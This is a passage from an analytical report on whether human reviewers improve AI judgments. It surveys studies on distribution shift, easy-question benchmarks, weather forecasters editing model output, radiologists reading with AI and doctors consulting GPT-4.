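Inputs can also change unintentionally, as when an agency uses a system on a population missing from the system's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that earlier experiments had favoured the AI by drawing test cases from the same pool as the training cases, and they expected people to perform better relative to the AI on cases from outside that pool.

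The researchers used three tasks. In the first two, participants read a short profile of a defendant and predicted whether that person would break the terms of pretrial release (one task) or reoffend within two years (the other). In the third, participants read a short online biography and picked the person's occupation from a list of five. The researchers trained simple linear models on defendants aged at least 25 (26 for the reoffending task) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the shifted cases. They chose these cutoffs to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible.

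The researchers recruited 1,296 participants online for each task, and each person judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. One-sixth worked without any AI help. A third studied the AI's predictions and explanations on practice cases but then worked alone. The remaining half also saw its predictions on the test cases. Some participants could edit a case and watch the prediction change. This made many of them rate the help as more useful but did not make them more accurate.

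Without AI help, people scored as follows:

| Task | Human, familiar | AI, familiar | Human, shifted | AI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Occupation | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI's accuracy fell by 7.5 to 13.4 points when the cases changed. Human accuracy fell by about 5 points on each of the two tasks about defendants and rose by 5 on the one about occupations. So human accuracy held up better than the AI's in all three tasks, as Liu and colleagues had expected.

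Complementarity still did not appear in any of the three tasks. On familiar cases, the AI alone did significantly better than the teams in every task, whatever form of help the participants had. On shifted cases, it still beat all the teams at identifying occupations. Some teams did slightly better than the AI on the tasks about defendants, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The shift narrowed the gap between the teams and the AI in all three tasks.

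Matching the AI on shifted defendants was also a modest achievement, since the AI scored only 55% or 56% and a coin toss would have scored 50%. The teams caught up mainly because the AI had become almost useless, and their own predictions were little better.

On pretrial violations, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on shifted cases than on familiar ones. The same drop occurred among participants who never saw a prediction, because their own judgments coincided with the AI's errors less often. The drop is therefore not good evidence that people recognised faulty predictions when they saw them, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people can detect the AI's mistakes better when the inputs change.

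In the occupation task, the gap narrowed for a different reason. In terms of the break-even formula, reviewers spoiled a smaller share of right answers on short biographies than on long ones, but they were no better at correcting wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts left people less sure of their own answers, so they overruled the AI less.

The design also shows that a shift can be hard to notice. A 22-year-old defendant doesn't look unusual unless the reviewer knows that the model learned only from older people. Real judges might have known more about young defendants than these participants did, but they would still have needed to know what was missing from the training data.

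### How reviewers respond when the AI gets worse

More recent work helps explain why a drop in the AI's accuracy does not automatically make its reviewers useful. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed five experiments with 1,074 participants in total. In a chess experiment, the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. Participants' results fell sharply, then partly recovered over the ten remaining trials as they adapted. The AI had changed rather than the positions, but a reviewer who meets shifted inputs without warning faces much the same problem.

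Wrong advice also lowered people's accuracy in the studies of art and skin disease that Liu reanalysed. In the art study, the people least misled by wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. They seem to have been more sceptical of advice in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found an even more consistent effect in data from three experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did better than both the AI and people working alone. On each of the 23 questions that the AI got wrong, the teams scored lower than people working alone. Their whole lead over unaided people came from questions that the AI got right, where they gained between 6 and 25 percentage points. The teams must still have corrected some of the AI's errors, or they could not have beaten it, but seeing the wrong answer made people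 worse at finding the right one. If new inputs increase the number of wrong answers, reviewers will be misled in this way more often.

One remedy would be for reviewers to answer before they see the AI's answer. Another is to tell them how reliable the AI is, but *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that figures from one dataset become unreliable when the inputs change. Formulas for combining human and AI answers have a similar problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted such formulas to forecasts on some topics and tested them on others. On some of the new topics, these formulas did about as well as formulas fitted to the topic itself, or better. But the relationship between human and AI forecasts varied across topics in ways that were hard to anticipate.

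### Questions that are easy for people

AI systems also fail on some inputs that people would not find unusual. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that they considered easy for people, covering 20 basic skills. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a starting question and three close variants.

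The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants of the same question. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

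Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's questions in a way that limits its use for estimating how often AI fails on easy questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if failing it would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam will therefore contain far more questions that models get wrong than a random sample of easy questions would. The selection was also one-sided, because the researchers looked for questions that models had failed and people would find easy. A set of easy questions that some people had failed might make people look unreliable too.

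Even on these selected questions, a reviewer would have little room to improve on the best models. If a model is 97% accurate, even a reviewer who catches every error would lower accuracy by wrongly changing more than about one in 32 of the correct answers, and people sometimes miscount objects or misread signs.

The errors would also be easy to overlook. A picture of coffee mugs looks easy, so someone who checked only difficult-looking questions would skip it, even though the AI may struggle with it. A more promising approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and look for conflicting answers. The best five models could all find right answers in every family when they had several tries, so their answers should often conflict where they are unreliable. A person could then check only the conflicts, without having to guess which inputs are unusual.

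Human leads on questions like these may not last long either. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that test everyday reasoning, many of them with tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench team once stated on its website that they did better than every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but it has since crossed that statement out. The 1.8-point lead was uncertain even then, because only nine people took the test.

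### People go wrong on unfamiliar inputs too

Researchers often show that an AI's accuracy drops on altered inputs without measuring whether people's accuracy drops too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), for example, changed the wording of questions from a widely used multiple-choice exam. Six models' scores fell by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. This suggests that the models had partly relied on familiar wording. The result would favour a human reviewer only if people's scores fell less on the same changes, and unfamiliar wording can confuse people too.

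People no longer have an advantage over models in recognizing unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (2025) tested both on pictures with strange distortions, chosen because models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Across 11,400 human trials in a controlled laboratory, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. But people and models often failed on different pictures. Their error consistency, which is 0 when errors overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 when they overlap completely, ranged from 0 to 0.4. A person could still have corrected some of the models' mistakes, but only by knowing which pictures to override.

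People and AI can also make the same mistakes. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) gave people the same questions as a group of early language models. The people were expected to score around 90%, but they fell for some of the trick questions and gave surprising answers to some that had seemed trivial. Their wrong answers were often the same as the models' or very similar. The models are long out of date, but people probably still make these kinds of errors. When a person and an AI give the same wrong answer, no disagreement alerts the reviewer, who may take the AI's mistake as confirmation.

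A reviewer who cannot recognise unusual inputs may not be able to rely on the AI's stated confidence to flag them. KataGo's confidence did not flag them at all, and Xu and colleagues found weak confidence signals on deception tasks. Language models have also been badly overconfident on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam, an older benchmark with a similar name, consists of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces May 2026 results in which four leading models answered between 36% and 46% correctly, with calibration errors of 38 to 51 percentage points. Those questions were difficult and not necessarily unlike the training data, and newer models may be better calibrated. But with calibration errors that large, a reviewer who checked only the answers a model marked as doubtful would have missed many of its mistakes.

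## Weather forecasting: decades of people correcting machine forecasts

National weather services measure the accuracy of both the computer's forecast and the version a person issues after editing it. Some of these records go back about 50 years, so they show how much the edits helped as the computer forecasts improved. They also avoid the problem that draws cause in chess, because every forecast has a measurable error.

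### From the model to the issued forecast

A weather forecast is made in three stages. First, a numerical model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from current observations and solves the equations of physics to calculate the coming weather step by step. A statistical program then corrects the output for errors the model has made before. The US National Weather Service has used one such method, model output statistics (MOS), since the 1970s. Finally, a forecaster compares the results of several models with recent observations and adjusts the forecast.

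*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters used and edited model output at the Weather Service's national centre for rain and medium-range forecasts. For rain, they relied on observations for the first 6 to 12 hours and almost entirely on their own blends of models beyond 36 hours. They drew lines of equal rainfall by hand, and software turned the lines into a grid. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, they chose how much weight to give each model and could then edit the result at any of 448 places.

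Before the forecasters weighted the models, software subtracted each one's usual error at each place. It kept a running estimate of that error, or bias:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × latest error.

The centre set *w* at 2%. If a model suddenly began to run 5 degrees too warm, daily updates would take about 34 days to remove half of the error. This slow learning stops one odd day from distorting the correction, but the software therefore cannot fix an error that appears only in rare weather, whereas a forecaster who recognises the situation might be able to.

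### The human lead over single models

Novak and colleagues judged rain forecasts by their threat score. The threat score is the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where it was forecast, observed or both. A perfect forecast scores 1. They mostly set the threshold for heavy rain at one inch (25 mm) in 24 hours.

The first-day score of the main American global model, the GFS, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. Over the same period, the centre's forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than both the GFS and a second American model, the NAM. At its long-term rate of improvement, the GFS would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier calculation for 2001 gave 14 years, so the forecasters' lead had barely shrunk in a decade.

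Forecasters kept their lead because they worked from the models and improved along with them. They also had newer information, as their first-day forecast came out five hours after the GFS output. Their lead over the stronger model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was only 5% to 15%, but it nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012. Novak and colleagues suggest that forecasters were learning when to depart from the ECMWF model.

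Forecasters had a smaller lead in maximum temperature. They beat MOS by 4% to 5%, even though they issued their forecasts four hours before the MOS output they were compared with. Novak and colleagues estimated that this lead equaled about five years of model progress. It had shrunk over three decades and then grown again from about 2005. Part of the long decline reflects a harder test. The Weather Prediction Center's *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* explain that the official comparison used an older statistical method until 1995 and MOS from 1998.

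Forecasters' advantage over the GFS model in predicting an inch of rain was about as large on the third day of the forecast as on the first, although some meteorologists expected people to help most at short range. The advantage depended on timing only for three inches or more, which Novak and colleagues used to represent dangerous rain. For those amounts, forecasters did much better than some models on the first day, but there was no significant difference by the third.

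### What happens when the baseline is a blend

All these leads are over a single model. Novak and colleagues also tested the forecasters against automatic products that combined several model runs and corrected their biases:

| Forecast | Baseline | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, day 1 | NAM and GFS | 20–40% better |
| Rain, day 1 | ECMWF model | 5–15% better |
| Rain, days 1 and 3 (2012) | Corrected blend of models | No significant difference |
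| Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | MOS from the GFS | 4–5% better |
| Maximum temperature, days 5–7 (2012) | Corrected average of ECMWF runs | Significantly worse |

Human forecasters' 13-year lead in rain forecasting disappears when their forecasts are compared with the blend. The blend was also ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline for the first day's forecast and nearly four hours before their deadline for the third day's. Novak and colleagues wrote that their results raised the question of whether human superiority had ended.

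There were signs of this a decade earlier. *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005) compared a year of official forecasts for 29 American locations with MOS output from three models. A simple average of the three matched or beat the human forecasts at nearly every location, and an average weighted by each model's past performance did better still. People did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from the seasonal norm, but this doesn't show that they beat the three-model average in those cases.

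A preliminary study by Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics*, shows how much the baseline matters. It covered 30 locations from July to early November 2003 and averaged MOS output from four models. These are the average temperature errors:

| Forecast | All days | Days with a change of at least 10°F |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four MOS forecasts | 2.29°F | 3.48°F |
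| Human | 2.35°F | 3.64°F |
| Best single MOS forecast | 2.56°F | 3.63°F |

Across all days, the human forecasters' error was 8% smaller than the best single MOS forecast's and 3% larger than that of the average of the MOS forecasts. The forecasters therefore look useful or slightly harmful depending on the baseline. They slightly beat the average on the first day's high, with an error of 2.04°F against 2.10°F, but trailed it by a larger margin on overnight lows.

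The forecasters also did not gain on days when the temperature changed sharply. This is consistent with the result for days far from the seasonal norm, because a heatwave can last a week with little change from day to day.

Averaging works because some of the models' errors cancel out. If four equally good models made independent errors, averaging their forecasts would roughly halve the typical error. Real models share many errors, and in this study averaging reduced the error by about 13%.

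Forecasters get some of the same benefit by looking at several models, so their lead over any one model comes partly from their own judgment and partly from information in the others. To measure what their judgment adds, a study has to compare them with the best automatic combination of the models they could see. Comparing them with a single model shows only whether to publish that model's output unedited.

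The Weather Service has since built such a combination into its routine. Its National Blend of Models, which became operational in January 2016 (Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth, 2017), calibrates each model on recent results and gives more weight to those that have lately done better (NOAA, 2026). Forecasters use the blend as a starting point. Mass (2018) showed Weather Service statistics in which the blend equalled or beat the forecasters up to a week ahead. He argued that the service's approach left forecasters too little time for work that could improve forecasts more.

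### Why an advantage could survive on rare days

An average over all days mostly reflects ordinary days, when a good blend leaves little to correct. Suppose the blend is off by 2°F on 95 days in 100 and by 8°F on the other five. A forecaster who edits every forecast raises the error on ordinary days to 2.1°F but cuts it to 7°F on the unusual days. The average error rises from 2.30°F to about 2.35°F, so the edits look harmful.

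But if each degree of error does 20 times as much harm on the unusual days, perhaps because farmers need warning of a killing freeze, the same edits reduce the total harm by about 9%. The forecaster would do better still by leaving the ordinary days' forecasts alone, which would lower the average error to 2.25°F. Novak and colleagues similarly recommend starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence is high.

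A weather service can learn which machine forecasts to leave unedited by measuring their accuracy. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has dashboards for "Evidence Targeted Automation" that compare competing forecast systems, according to *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024).

A blend is likely to be weakest on unusual days. Statistical corrections learn from repeated errors, and rare weather provides few examples. Averaging can also blur an event. If half the models predict a snowstorm over a city and half predict that it will stay offshore, the average is a moderate snowfall that none of them predicted. Sims, Young and colleagues (2020), in *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events*, likewise expected that the blend might not be the best guidance for every event, even though it scored well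 over long periods.

It is less certain whether forecasters use this opportunity. Novak and colleagues found that when people changed a temperature by at least 8°F (4.4°C) from the MOS value, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%, compared with about 5% for small changes. But MOS was the weaker baseline, and other models may already have indicated the same large change. In forecasts of three inches of rain or more, people did no better than the corrected blend.

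*An Evaluation of WPC's Warm-Season Forecasts of Extreme Precipitation* (Stovern, 2025) reports that the centre's forecasts of extreme rain have improved overall since 2012 but have stagnated or even got worse in inland regions. These results describe the issued forecasts and do not separate the forecasters' contribution from that of the models.

### Machine-learning models and hurricanes

Machine-learning weather models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, rather than solving the equations of physics. ECMWF put its first one into operation on 25 February 2025. That July it added an ensemble, a set of slightly different runs that shows the range of likely outcomes. NOAA launched its own suite of global models in December (WeatherNation, *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025).

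Early models of this kind had trouble with extreme weather. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) tested four of them on Storm Ciarán, which killed sixteen people in northern Europe. All four captured the storm's large-scale structure but underestimated its strongest winds.

The best recent comparison between human forecasters and AI models comes from the US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum wind speed) up to five days ahead. Its forecasters first used AI models in real-time operations in 2025. People and AI therefore produce the official forecast together, and the centre also scores each model alone. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts only with versions of the models that would have been available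 before the forecasters' deadline.

Forecasters predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than nearly every model in 2025, but Google DeepMind's model did better at some lead times. It was slightly more accurate at 12 to 72 hours in the Atlantic, and more accurate at 48 to 120 hours in the eastern Pacific, where the official forecasts set accuracy records.

The gap then widened. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, and cover the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October.

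Some of that gap may be deliberate. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials cannot easily plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smaller average error but shifted erratically. Franklin thought the official forecasts settled on the right track sooner. It is unclear how much accuracy the centre loses this way, and software could also smooth a model's successive forecasts.

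Forecasters have done better against the models on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, they beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about level with DeepMind's model at other ranges. In 2026 they were again about level with it, but HCCA, an automatic blend that corrects its component models for bias, had the best results up to early September.

The human advantage is clearest in forecasting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (35 mph) within 24 hours. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that forecasters detected more of the 2025 Atlantic episodes than any real-time model, including DeepMind's. The forecasters also had a higher critical success index, also called the threat score.

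Hurricane Melissa was the most important case. The forecasters warned almost three days ahead that it would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, and their intensity forecasts beat every model's at nearly every lead time. DeepMind's track forecasts for the storm were comparable to theirs or slightly better, according to slides from NOAA.

This test may favour forecasters who predict rapid intensification too often, because it includes only storms that did intensify rapidly and so doesn't count false alarms on other storms. A broader comparison in the 2026 verification report also includes cases in which rapid intensification was forecast but did not happen. It covers 2023 to 2025, so two of its three seasons came before forecasters used AI models. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every range. In the eastern Pacific,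 they were among the best up to 36 hours, but some models and blends had smaller errors at longer ranges.

Forecasters also owe part of their lead in these cases to the models. Cangialosi and colleagues credit better regional models and the new AI ensembles with giving forecasters the confidence to predict more extreme intensities.

Forecasters can also add value by knowing a model's weaknesses. ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. A forecaster who knew this could use the track and ignore the intensity. This advantage may not last, because developers can correct a known fault. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a fix for the model's single-run version that cut its intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

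Evidence on the rarest events will build up slowly. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification, but the Atlantic produced only one hurricane in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

For everyday temperature and rain, the published comparisons of forecasters with machine forecasts stop before machine-learning models came into use. The detailed comparison by Novak and colleagues ends in 2012, and the Weather Prediction Center's monthly charts comparing its temperature forecasts with the national blend are dated December 2019. The right baseline for a new comparison is also still being developed. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (October 2026) reports no known earlier analysis of what an AI ensemble adds to a blend. Forecasters had already lost their average lead to simpler blends by 2012, so they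 probably add little accuracy to the new blends on ordinary days, but nobody appears to have published a comparison that would confirm this.

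## Medicine: doctors reviewing AI readings and diagnoses

A doctor who overrules an AI system may never find out whether that helped, unlike a weather forecaster who edits a temperature forecast, who finds out within days. This is because many conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. Medical researchers therefore often compare diagnoses with the consensus of several specialists, or wait years to see which patients fall ill.

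Hospitals can combine doctors and AI in different ways. A doctor may see the AI's output and make every decision, or the AI may sort the cases so that some get more of the doctors' attention. More recently, doctors have begun to consult language models about a diagnosis much as they might consult a colleague.

### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied the arrangement in which the doctor decides. In the experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues first reported in 2023, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray by itself, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays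 and was given only the image.

The standard of comparison was the judgment of five experienced chest specialists. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the time it gave a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A statistical formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own reached 0.88. So the radiologists knew something the AI did not, and could in principle add to its accuracy. Some of that knowledge came from the clinical history, which cut the radiologists' average error by 4%.

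Yet radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't. The predictions did influence them, shrinking the average gap between their probability estimates and the AI's by 18%, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but misled those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the condition. Reading with the AI took about 4% longer.

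Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × strength of the AI's evidence.

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated *d* was 0.88 and their *b* was only 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. Underweighting alone does not make decisions worse, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction will miss some chances to correct a decision but will improve every decision they do change.

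The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, and then the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, it looks like further evidence of disease, and the estimated weights would move the radiologist up to about 67%. But the AI has examined the same suspicious shadow. If it typically reports 50% on images that radiologists rate at 60%, then 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should have moved down. In about 22% of assessments, treating the AI as independent shifted the estimate in the wrong direction like this. Seeing the prediction made radiologists less accurate on those cases, and urging them to trust the AI more would increase the error.

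The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and radiologists had seen only fifty example predictions before they started. More practice might have taught them when its predictions were informative. But a better AI would not remove the problem of shared evidence, because its predictions would still be based on the same X-ray the radiologists see.

### Which radiologists gain, and what happens over time

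About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. A hospital that could identify them in advance could give the AI's predictions only to them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the participants on 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited. Results tended to be worse when the AI was wrong.

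Weaker radiologists also did not reliably gain more from the AI. Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between skill and improvement when they measured the two on separate cases. They found a strong one when they deliberately used the same cases for both, but that method is misleading. A radiologist who by chance reads a case unusually badly without the AI will probably do better on it the next time, with or without help, so using the same cases makes the AI look more helpful than it was.

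Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, also kept the cases separate but looked at all 227 radiologists and measured their calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Accuracy across the 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more. The calibration result lost statistical significance when Martin used a finer measure of calibration, so it is too fragile to use for choosing reviewers, although it is plausible that people who know how often they are wrong would use advice better.

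These radiologists worked with the AI for a few sessions at most, but reviewers' behaviour can change a great deal in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

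If the share of false flags stayed the same, radiologists must have rejected some correct flags at the start, accepted some false ones later, or both. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone. By the end of the study, each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans per month, so they may have had less time to question the tool's flags, but they may also have learned that the flags were usually right. Patient mortality didn't change, but a modest change in the quality of review wouldn't show up in deaths.

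### When the AI decides which cases get more attention

If doctors are bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's, a hospital could avoid asking them to do so. One way is learned deferral, in which a rule fitted to past cases routes each new case to either the doctor or the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated such a rule from their experiment. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who had seen the prediction. When the predicted probability was below 20%, the AI alone did better than radiologists who had its help. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best when they had not seen its prediction.

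The best rule also depends on what a mistake costs. The researchers priced a human reading at $10 and assumed a false alarm was half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which roughly matched the radiologists' own decisions. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That policy led to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and saved about $4.90 per patient in reading costs.

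The same radiologists who added nothing when they reviewed the AI's predictions were valuable as independent readers on about half of the cases. But this is a calculation from past cases, and no hospital has followed the rule in the experiment. The calculation covers only one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they only received those that were difficult for the AI.

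A large trial in Sweden tested a more cautious kind of sorting on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, the AI sent each scan to either one radiologist or two, and also helped them detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with standard double reading. The 105,915 women in the analysis entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, and epocrates gives the specificity:

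| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not. The trial did achieve its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse on interval cancers.

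Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers do not fall. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which implies roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. The AI group had almost 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early could still save lives, and ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years. But some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

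The trial had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it cannot show complementarity. Its results support replacing the second radiologist on many scans, which cut reading workload by 44% in the interim analysis, but it is unclear what the remaining radiologist contributed. That radiologist may have caught many of the AI's mistakes, or the AI might have done equally well alone. The radiologists also had the AI's help in detecting cancers, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of better sorting from that of advice.

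### Doctors who consult a language model

A language model can read the clinical history that the chest X-ray AI lacked, which removes one of the radiologists' advantages. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a model could improve doctors' diagnoses. In late 2023, the study randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Both groups could use their normal reference sources.

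The doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, based on real patients whose details had never been public. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

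This became the best-known example of doctors failing to benefit from a stronger AI, but there is less evidence for the model's score than for the doctors', because it comes from three runs on six cases. One of the researchers also wrote and refined the model's instructions, whereas the doctors had to write their own. The correct final diagnosis earned only 2 of the 19 points, so a model that writes thorough lists of evidence could gain a large lead without being much better at naming the disease.

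Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better if they learned to write better prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that their trial did not test this or any other explanation for the doctors' small gain. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined the chat logs from two trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or asked short questions as if using a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores, which counts against the simplest version of the prompting theory, that doctors gain little because they don't give the model enough of the case.

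The type of task also mattered. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 doctors that began at almost the same time. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on questions about how to treat and manage patients.

### Trials with better workflows and trained doctors

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) repeated the diagnostic test with the same cases and scoring but redesigned the conversation between doctor and model. The researchers set up a version of GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and explain where the two agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's assessment before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

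Doctors did better with the model in both arrangements, scoring 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 85% when they saw its opinion first, up from 75% before they consulted it. The model alone scored 87% in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 90%. Neither figure is significantly different from the doctors' scores with the model, so the trial does not establish that the doctors made the model's answers worse, and there is no sign that they improved them.

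When doctors answered first and then consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the model's assessments were not fully independent of the doctors', which made them less likely to expose the doctors' errors. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, and the transcripts suggested that it often failed to do so.

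*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. It used a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o, and all the doctors first completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and recognise its mistakes. Doctors with the model scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers led the work. This gain is far larger than in either American trial of diagnosis, though the doctors' lower starting score left more room to improve. Because both groups had the training, the comparison does not show how much it contributed.

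| Trial and model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 as second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 as first opinion | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | above 71% |

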